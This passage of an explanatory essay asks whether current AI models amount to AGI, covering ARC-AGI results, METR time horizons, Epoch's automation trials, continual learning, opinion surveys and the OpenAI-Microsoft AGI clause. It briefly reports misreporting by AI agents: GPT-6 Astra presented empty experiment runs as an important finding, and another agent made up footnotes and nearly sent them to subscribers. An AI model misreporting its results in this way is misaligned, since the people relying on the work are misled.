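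*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) applied this method to 591 models and 12 tests. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. The common factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 tests.

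Success on many tests predicts success on another test, at least when the other test is of a similar kind. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, took 96 combinations of model and effort setting that had scores on all of twelve benchmarks, then predicted the scores on each benchmark from the average of the other eleven. Four of the twelve were meant to resemble paid work or multi-step tool use, so the prediction for each of those four drew on three similar benchmarks. For these four, the average explained about 77% of the differences between models. Describing each model with three numbers instead of one raised this to about 81%.

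It is much harder to say what the factor is. Suppose a researcher tests children with between one and ten years of schooling. Their scores in history, spelling and arithmetic will rise together because all three depend on schooling, but this doesn't show how well any of them would do in a subject the school doesn't teach. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* notes that language models likewise train on overlapping collections of text, which could produce the correlations without any shared ability to reason. Newer models also tend to be better at everything, and in Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the common factor.

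The factor also doesn't indicate how capable a model is. Researchers have found common factors in dogs and orangutans as well as in people. Gignac and a colleague have proposed using "AGI" for the pattern of correlations, but under that definition even a group of weak models could have AGI.

Finally, some of the tests are nearly redundant. Three of the knowledge scores that Ilić and Gignac used correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with one another, and none of their tests covered spatial ability or memory. They left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has already learned.

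The correlation between scores on different tests may also be weakening as developers specialise their models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that one number predicts most scores well, but it also describes a second pattern, "Claudiness", in which a model is strong at programming and weak at vision and mathematics. This profile is common among Anthropic's Claude models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found that the main factor explained 92% of the variance in scores in 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models appeared. The later figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence of a change.

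### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Correlations between existing tests can't show how a model would do on something new. In 2019 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed measuring that directly. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", or how little a system needs in order to become good at new things. In a much simplified form, his formula is

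$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}.$$

"Difficulty of generalising" means how far the task is from what the system has already practised. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at a new game, one after 50 games and the other after 50 million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition. Legg and Hutter's formula, by contrast, does not account for how much an agent's makers trained it beforehand.

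Nobody can calculate either formula exactly, so Chollet also made a practical test, a set of puzzles that later took the name ARC-AGI.

#### A puzzle of this kind

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. This small puzzle, invented here as an illustration, uses letters for colours and dots for empty squares:

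```
Example 1             Example 2             Test

. R .     . . .       G . .     . . .       B . R
. . .  →  . . .       . . R  →  G . .       . G .  →  ?
B . .     B R .       G . .     G . R       . . R
```

In the first example the red square moves down two rows, while the blue one is already at the bottom and stays there. One possible rule is that every coloured square moves to the bottom row. The second example rules this out, because the upper green square stops on top of the lower one. The squares seem to fall and pile up, keeping their colours and columns. Applying that rule to the test grid gives:

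```
. . .
. . R
B G R
```

Real puzzles use larger grids and up to ten colours, and the solver must get every square right. Chollet tried to make the puzzles depend only on knowledge nearly everyone has, such as what an object is and how to count. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers keep the puzzles for the main tests off the web, so memorising old answers should not help much.

### From GPT-3 to the second version

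These are some results from OpenAI models on the three versions of the test. Where a cell has two scores, the model ran under two different set-ups.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | | |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | | |
| December 2024 | o3 (early version) | 75.7% / 87.5% | | |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | | 52.9% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
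| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% / 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% / 100% |

For four years, making language models larger hardly improved their scores on the ARC puzzles. GPT-4o could write essays and programs but solved only about 5% of the puzzles, while two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). This was good evidence for Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence.

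Then o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing. It worked through each puzzle at length before answering, which Chollet estimated cost about $30 per puzzle in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one, according to Science News. OpenAI had also trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles. Practice might improve a person's score too, but under Chollet's definition it counts against the system.

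Critics disagreed about what the test measured. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News that nothing about it was general, calling it "so specific and weird." José Hernández-Orallo, who studies the measurement of intelligence, suggested that it might partly test whether a model can interpret images, since earlier language models solved similar puzzles when someone described the grids in words. If so, the low scores before o3 had underestimated those models' reasoning.

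The second version, from March 2025, had harder puzzles. At least two members of the public had solved each one without training. AI systems started near zero again, and none scored above 5% in early 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. By November 2025 the best entry in the test's annual competition had reached 24%, at 20 cents per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry a year later scored 91.25%.

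Some of this progress probably came from training on puzzles in the same format. In 2025 testers noticed a model using the puzzles' standard number code for colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. This suggests that its training data contained ARC puzzles. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million weights, fewer than the smallest GPT-2, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for the second version after training from scratch. A system can therefore solve a good share of these puzzles without being general in any wider sense.

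### Games without instructions

The third version, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. At each step the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of allowed actions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player gets no explanation of the objects, the rules or how to win. A player has to try things, guess the rules and revise the guesses.

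The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it takes. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, first had about 500 members of the public play the games, then calculated the median number of actions among those who completed each level. A system gets 100% if it finishes every level of every game without exceeding that level's median. This scoring method is close to Chollet's definition, because each action is a piece of experience with the game.

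The best models again started near zero on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Such models were already solving olympiad mathematics by then, so their success on other hard tests had poorly predicted their performance on this one.

#### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% on this test with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes the game's state to the model, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember.

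The standard harness is the same for every company's models. It carried forward only the notes Astra wrote at each step, and the rest of Astra's reasoning was lost. The other harness, the "provider adapter", used OpenAI's own features to keep Astra's hidden reasoning between steps and to condense the earlier part of the session when the session grew too long.

Astra also ran at several effort settings, which control how much it reasons before acting:

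| Effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous numbers are the best results in each column, and they came from different effort settings. The gap was 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. Astra did well at every setting when its reasoning was preserved.

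In July 2026, OpenAI had already reported a large gain for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same two changes, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. Zeng and colleagues used a more elaborate harness that had models write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened in the game. They reported scores of about 99% on the public games with two Anthropic models, though ARC Prize had not verified the result.

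Neither of Astra's two set-ups told it the rules of a game, so the 99.9% is fair evidence that the model and its memory features together can learn these games. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The 62.7% is better for comparing companies, and it also shows a weakness: Astra did much worse when it had to judge for itself what was worth writing down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, at 81.2%.

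#### Why a perfect score does not prove AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called Astra's results a major milestone but did not call Astra AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Many real tasks have none of these features. Someone starting a business, for example, can't go back and retry a decision, and may not know for years whether it was right.

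ARC Prize had said when it launched the games that a top score would not prove AGI, so it does not seem to have changed its standard after the result. It also acknowledged that one of its predictions had failed. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they won, but Astra needed about half as many on average as people did.

Marcus took a similar view in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He was impressed that Astra kept compact notes on the objects and rules of each game, since he had long argued that AI needs explicit models of the world. But he thought the main question was how robust this ability was, and expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks.

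### What would count against each side

The history of ARC-AGI gives some support to both explanations. Models that already did well on almost everything else at first scored near zero on each new version, as the coverage explanation predicts. But models took less time to do well on each version, from five years for the first to about sixteen months for the second and under six months for the third. Developers may have become faster at training for a new test, or the models may have needed less special preparation each time.

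Astra's result counts against a simple version of the coverage explanation, in which models only repeat what they have seen, because the games in its official test were not public. It doesn't rule out a subtler version, in which training on similar games helped. Public examples had been available for more than five months, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether it trained Astra on games like them.

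Testing a model that was finished before the test was published would give a much clearer result. If the model learned several unrelated kinds of task about as quickly as ordinary people, with no new training and no software written for them, it would be hard to argue that its breadth came only from coverage. The tasks would have to include more than games on a grid. The evidence would be stronger still if irrelevant changes to the tasks lowered the model's performance no more than they lowered people's.

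The opposite result would be another test that most people can do on their first attempt but on which finished models score close to zero, even with their memory features on. If scores then rose only after developers trained new models on that type of task, this would be strong evidence against the claim that current models are general in Chollet's sense.

The next version, ARC-AGI-4, may provide some of this evidence. Faisal reports that it should appear in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Its first scores will be informative only when compared with those of ordinary people, who may also find such tasks hard.

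## Can the systems work and keep learning without help?

Many people who accept that language models can do a broad range of tasks still won't call them AGI. They object that the models need a person to check much of their work, or that they don't retain what they learn on the job. A system can work unsupervised without being able to learn, or learn without being able to work unsupervised. The program that controls a power station may run unattended for years and learn nothing, while a good apprentice learns quickly but needs supervision.

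### Who sets these requirements

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a June 2025 essay that lasting learning matters. He had spent about a hundred hours building tools that used language models to help produce his podcast, for example by tidying transcripts. The models did the work passably, but they didn't improve with feedback the way a human editor would have over a few months.

He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play that way, however good the notes were.

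That October, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that it would take about a decade to make AI agents work properly. Agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Karpathy wanted agents that could do the work of an employee or an intern. He said they couldn't, partly because nobody could tell a model something and expect it to remember.

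In November, Ilya Sutskever described a different goal to Patel. He said a human being wouldn't qualify as AGI under the usual idea of it, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continuing to learn. He imagined releasing a system like a very bright, eager 15-year-old, which would then learn one job or another. On this view, a model that knows every profession but can't learn a new one isn't general in the way that matters.

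In September 2026 Joscha Bach added efficiency as a standard, telling Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need vast computing power for even the simplest query. Ben Goertzel applied a different standard, creativity, and thought GPT-6 Astra lacked it.

The usual reply is that nobody expects one person to meet all these requirements. New doctors work under supervision, and experienced writers have editors. Most people lack the kind of creative spark Goertzel probably had in mind. Chen and colleagues argued that a system could be intelligent without acting on its own initiative or learning efficiently.

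This reply works well against anyone who demands everything at once, but less well against Patel. People put up with supervising a trainee partly because they expect the trainee to need less supervision soon. If the trainee forgot every correction overnight, the supervision would never end. So a lack of lasting learning also makes it harder for a system to become independent.

### How long a task a model can finish

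The research organisation METR measures independence by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and works out how long a skilled person would need for each. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model's own running time may be much shorter.

METR's original method assumes that success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is

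$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b},$$

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. For GPT-5, METR reported a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. These two figures make *b* about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would finish about 39% of four-hour tasks, and would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. The last figure stretches the curve well beyond the evidence, but it shows why a long 50% horizon doesn't mean that a model can work unsupervised.

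Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked the time-horizon method using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth in time horizons therefore looks more impressive than it was. This doesn't apply to recent growth, which has been at much longer task lengths.

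METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. In February, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) had forecast a length of roughly one day by the end of the year.

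The update also has weaknesses. Most of the figures for how long people take on the new tasks are estimates, and most of the tasks have answers that a program can check. METR added a few that depend on judgement. In one, models designed tests of AI that METR might use in its own research. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", but METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs good enough to use. A year earlier, every model had been clearly below the bar. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

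### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how the company's agents do on work its own researchers give them. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those involving writing the code that serves models to users.

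These rates are much lower than METR's results would suggest. If GPT-5's curve kept its shape and its horizon grew to 40 hours, the model would finish about 89% of three-hour tasks. The comparison is rough because newer models may have a different curve and OpenAI's researchers choose what to hand over. But the investor Ramez Naam found a similar gap at a stricter standard, 80% success. Faisal reports that Naam estimated models could do real tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were about 5 and 11 hours, or 33 and 41 times higher.

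A likely reason is that a test comes with clear instructions and everything needed to finish it, while a task inside a company may depend on old code, unwritten preferences and a conversation from last week. OpenAI's researchers still find the agents worth using. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, so an agent that fails half the time can still be useful to someone who can tell when it has failed.

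### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, to a standard a client would accept. When it launched in October 2025, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects. Import AI (2026) reported that by July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 16.1%, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. That is rapid progress from a very low start, and newer models have come out since.

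Models score much higher on office tasks that mostly involve documents and spreadsheets. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting that would take a professional several hours, and the best model listed scores 75.5%. Mercor has an interest in such tests because it sells services to AI developers, but the difference from the freelance results probably has more to do with the kind of work, since a banking task doesn't require a model to judge whether an animation looks right.

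#### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round, in which six models each attempted 11 tasks. These covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and planning new studies. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

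In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. They still counted this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had handed it in.

In one task, Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported the empty runs as an important finding about the models. A person who made this mistake would need a supervisor, even if they wrote good code.

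*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of the newer models it covered met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes it hard for them to check their own work.

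Eleven tasks at one organisation can't represent office work in general, and the rules were stricter than those for employees, who can ask questions and revise a draft. Epoch had also dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that models can do, the remaining tasks will always make automation look some way off.

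Feedback doesn't always fix the work, though. In February Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, gave Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments on an article over two rounds and concluded that he would rather rewrite it from scratch. Another agent made up the footnotes while moving one of his articles to the newsletter site Substack, and at one point its cursor was over the button that would have sent them to more than ten thousand subscribers.

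Agents have become better at using computers since then. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task. The previous model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

When Ethan Mollick tried Fable 5.2, he found fewer plain mistakes but a similar need for supervision. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It researched all 35 major works and built a website about them, which he thought would have taken people months. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a childish game. Fable "did not notice any of these problems itself", though it fixed each one within minutes once he pointed it out.

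He also asked it to launch a business that needed no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Its plan would have impressed him if it had come from a team of MBA students. He stopped before learning whether it could run the business, so the experiment shows that it could plan well but not that it could work independently. He added that he would have doubts about a person who promised the same thing.

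### Three ways to learn

Arguments about whether models learn often mix up three things:

| Kind of learning | What changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The text in front of the model | Until the session ends or the text drops out |
| Stored notes | A file that software adds to later prompts | As long as someone keeps the file |
| Changes to weights | The network itself | Until later training overwrites it |

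Suppose an accountant tells a model that one client's invoices always leave out the sales tax. The model can take this into account for the rest of the session. If its software saves a note and finds it when needed, the model can do so again next week. If the company trains the model on the correction, the model may no longer need the note.

Today's leading chatbots and agents use in-context learning, and many also store notes. Their weights generally stay the same during use. Developers change the weights when they train a new version, and businesses can pay to train a copy on their own examples, but neither lets a model learn as it works.

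Notes are enough for a fact about invoices, but they are less useful for skills that people find hard to put into words, which was Patel's point about the saxophone. They also depend on how well the model judges what to write down, which was Astra's weakness on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* for July 2026 introduced a test of whether models improve with practice. Models play a complex board game called *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly and can try to learn from their mistakes. The results showed little evidence of improvement, but they came before GPT-6 and Fable 5.2, so they may not hold for the newest models.

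Progress at another game, *Slay the Spire*, shows the difference between a model learning and a company training better models. In six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of attempts at its basic difficulty, according to Mantell and Stewart. That improvement came with the release of new models rather than from any single model practising.

Researchers can make lasting changes to a model's weights, but new training often damages what the model already knew. In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues published *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, which describes a method for reducing this damage. They gave a model a demonstration of a new skill in its prompt, then trained the same model to respond similarly without the demonstration, which turned in-context learning into a change in the weights. In their experiments a model learned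 several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones.

The method shows that lasting learning is possible in a language model, but learning a few skills from prepared demonstrations is much less than what a worker does over years in a job. A worker has to notice what is worth learning, often without being given an example. A company that let its model learn from every customer would also have to keep one customer's secrets from reaching another and stop people from teaching the model something harmful.

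### A job with ten kinds of task

Suppose an insurance company employs ten claims handlers, who each spend four hours a week on each of ten kinds of task, such as checking policies, comparing repair quotes and writing letters. A model learns to do nine of the ten kinds so well that nobody needs to check the results. It can now do 90% of the work, measured by tasks, which might satisfy an economic definition of AGI, but it can't yet do any of the handlers' jobs in full.

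If the tenth task is phoning upset customers, the company has 40 hours of calls left each week. One person can make them all, so the company no longer needs the other nine. But if cheaper claims handling brings in ten times as many customers, there will be 400 hours of calls a week, enough to keep all ten people busy.

Now suppose the tenth task is noticing when a claim is unusual and the normal procedure would give the wrong result. The model still does the other nine well on ordinary claims, but someone has to look through everything to find the exceptions. If checking takes half as long as doing the work, each handler's share is 18 hours of checking and 4 hours of dealing with unusual claims. The company then has 220 hours of work a week and needs six people, or possibly more if some of the exceptions are urgent.

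The tenth task may also be one that nobody had listed. Ho gives the example of Epoch's podcast, for which the staff mostly prepare by writing questions in advance. If a model wrote better questions, the staff would still need someone who could understand the guest's answers and ask good follow-ups during the recording, and only then would they see how much of the job that was.

It also matters whether anyone can tell which task the model does badly. A model that is perfect at nine tasks and useless at the tenth averages 90%, and so does one that gets each of the ten right 90% of the time. A company using the first model can hand over nine tasks and stop checking them. If the second model's errors are independent, it will get a case involving all ten tasks entirely right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The software company Rox found a similar pattern when it tested leading models on 36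 sales tasks. Most averaged about 85% to 91% but fully completed only about 30% of the tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Rox’s Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%*.

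## How public, expert and company judgement moved from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, AI researchers, the American public and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, gave very different answers about how close AGI was. Researchers as a group gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better than people by 2047. American adults expected AGI in about two years. Altman said that OpenAI did not have it. In September 2026 his colleague Greg Brockman announced "the AGI era", but no large survey seems to have measured whether researchers agreed.

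### Researchers before and after ChatGPT

In late 2019, the year of GPT-2, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do all or almost all current human tasks by 2060, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues asked a similar question in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and also got 2060. They asked again in the autumn of 2023 and got 2047.

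Forecasts therefore hardly moved during the years that brought GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, then shifted 13 years earlier in little more than a year. The comparison with 2019 is rough because the wording was different, but Grace and her colleagues used the same wording in 2022 and 2023. Their result suggests that ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed many researchers' expectations, but not that researchers thought either system was AGI, since the typical forecast date was still more than 20 years away.

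Grace asked when "unaided machines" would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a much higher standard than matching a well-educated adult. It also doesn't require any one machine to be general, because thousands of narrow machines could meet it together.

The answers also depended heavily on wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds this problem in expert surveys generally. When Grace and her colleagues asked in 2023 about automating every occupation instead of every task, the forecast date was 2116. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation as well, so the researchers probably did not have one settled forecast in mind.

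#### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research. According to AAAI (2025), 475 people responded, about a fifth of them students. Two thirds worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. TechSpot reported that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

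The 76% figure may be based on far fewer than 475 people's answers, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. If a similar share to that 31% answered the AGI questions, that would be about 150 people.

The Decoder presented the result as scepticism about language models, but the question covered all current approaches. The question also left open whether AGI might come soon from a new method, or from a current method with a few additions, so someone who expected AGI by 2030 could have been among the 76%. It was not about whether any existing system was already AGI.

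It is also unclear what counted as "scaling up". Much of the progress after the survey came from training models to reason at length before they answered, and researchers might disagree about whether that was scaling up or a new approach.

In the same survey, 61.8% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. A few months later, language models working in ordinary language reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That counts against the majority's view, at least for mathematics.

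#### Individual researchers

Individual researchers changed their views in opposite directions. Geoffrey Hinton and Douglas Hofstadter came to expect human-level AI much sooner. Richard Sutton, known for his work on learning by trial and error, sided with Gary Marcus against language models. *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI* (Buntz, 2026) describes a lecture in which Marcus read out a line Sutton had written to him, "You were never alone, Gary".

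Marcus presented this as a conversion, because Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" had argued that methods that can use more computing power work best in the long run. But the essay was mostly about search and learning in fields such as chess and speech recognition. Sutton could believe all of it and still think that predicting text was the wrong thing to learn.

### What the public has been asked

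Most polls about AI are about its effects. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) puts that majority at 64%, and *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 73% are concerned about a threat to human survival. People can hold either opinion whether or not they think AGI exists.

Few polls come close to asking whether AGI exists. The most direct one, reported in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), asked 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023 when AGI would arrive, and people could answer that it already had. Excluding people who thought AGI would never arrive, the median answer was two years, according to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024).

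BroBible, relaying a New Scientist article, reported that 30% of Americans surveyed by Pauketat and colleagues thought AGI already existed, and described AGI as AI that can do any task a human can. But the researchers had deliberately left the term undefined so that people would answer according to their own understanding. Some respondents may have taken it to mean any impressive chatbot. The 30% is therefore better evidence that the term already sounded like a description of existing technology than that 30% of people thought machines could do any task a human can.

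In July 2026 YouGov asked 1,110 American adults how well AI could currently think compared with various people. A third (33%) said it could think better than the average person, 25% said about as well and 29% said worse. So 58% thought AI could think at least as well as the average person, which is the closest thing to a current figure for belief in human-level AI.

Opinions of AI varied with the kind of thinking a question required. For factual knowledge, 44% said AI was better than people and 18% said it was worse. For creativity, only 25% said it was better and 37% said it was worse. Many in the public evidently see AI's abilities as uneven, as researchers do.

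The answers also reflected people's opinions of each other. AI beat the average person by only 4 percentage points, but it beat Democrats by 13 and Republicans by 15, largely because each party's supporters rated the other side poorly. About half said AI was better at thinking than Donald Trump, and about half said it was better than Joe Biden. The poll is therefore a poor measure of how capable people think AI is.

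The 2023 and 2026 questions are too different to show whether belief in AGI has grown. YouGov has asked the same question twice a year since January 2021. One possible answer, according to Our World in Data's *Robots smarter than humans now* (2026), is that "most robots" have already become more intelligent than humans. The question has no good option for someone who thinks that ChatGPT is as clever as a person but a robot vacuum cleaner is not.

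Poll questions can also be out of date. On 21 November 2026, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked whether AI would be able to solve problems that the best mathematicians can't. By then, AI had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had been open for 80 years.

### A contract that depended on AGI

For several years, the question of whether AGI existed had legal consequences for OpenAI. When Microsoft invested in the company in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the arrangement from then on. In outline, it changed like this:

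| Date | Who could decide that AGI had arrived | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI | Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, if a panel of independent experts agreed | Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights and its share of revenue, but keep access to models until 2032 |
| April 2026 | No longer relevant | Payments continue until 2030 and Microsoft's licence until 2032, whatever OpenAI builds |

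The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which refers to "most economically valuable work", was too vague for a contract. In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a different definition in 2023. Under that definition, AGI would exist when OpenAI had systems that could earn its earliest investors the maximum profits they were entitled to, about $100 billion.

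Profit is a bad substitute for intelligence, although it is easier to measure. A narrow product could meet the definition if it sold extremely well, while a machine as capable as any human might not if rival companies sold similar machines cheaply.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's power to declare AGI on its own caused tension, because Microsoft worried that OpenAI might do so too early. The expert panel was meant to solve this problem. In Scientific American, Deni Ellis Béchard asked how such a panel would decide. The companies' announcement, OpenAI (2025), did not name the experts or describe a test.

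Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, did not expect AGI as the contract defined it "anytime soon". If the contract still defined AGI by profit, that forecast was mainly about money. Gizmodo reports that he also dismissed companies' declarations about their own systems as "benchmark hacking".

In February 2026 the companies said that their definition and process were unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison and The Decoder (*OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*) both concluded that the AGI clause was gone. According to Bauschard's *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026), Brockman acknowledged this in September and described AGI as more of a mission or a spiritual concept.

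By the time Brockman announced the AGI era, an OpenAI executive could say that without starting a dispute with one of the company's largest shareholders. There is no evidence that this was why he said it.

### "Superintelligence" and the claims about o3

In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. That June, Meta gathered its AI researchers into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and in November Microsoft formed its own superintelligence team. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, later called the term AGI "outdated".

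Adopting superintelligence as a goal let companies stop arguing about whether existing models had the breadth that AGI requires, because a company aiming for something greater doesn't have to say whether it has already reached AGI. The new goal did not settle that question, since superintelligence is a claim about depth.

Some outsiders thought AGI had arrived. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote, "I think it is AGI, seriously." He suggested that readers ask it a lot of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. His judgement, like Arram Sabeti's of GPT-3 five years earlier, was an educated user's impression from conversations with a model, though o3 was far more capable than GPT-3.

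François Chollet had already disagreed in December 2024, when an early version of o3 did well on his ARC-AGI puzzles. He wrote that he did not think it was AGI, because it still failed at some very easy tasks. He said people would know AGI had arrived when nobody could come up with tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Chollet and Cowen could agree on everything o3 did and still disagree about whether it was AGI, because Cowen judged it by its best answers and Chollet by its worst failures.

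### Huang, Brockman and GPT-6 Astra

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has used different definitions of AGI. In March 2024 he said that AI would reach AGI within five years if the term meant doing well on a set of tests, perhaps 8% better than most people. In 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. According to Buntz, he meant an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app, which is briefly popular and then "kind of dies away".

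One such success would be weak evidence of general intelligence, because if a million agents each released an app, one might become popular by luck. Huang also said that 100,000 such agents had zero chance of building a company like Nvidia. This doesn't contradict his claim, since hardly anyone could build Nvidia either, but it shows how modest the claim was.

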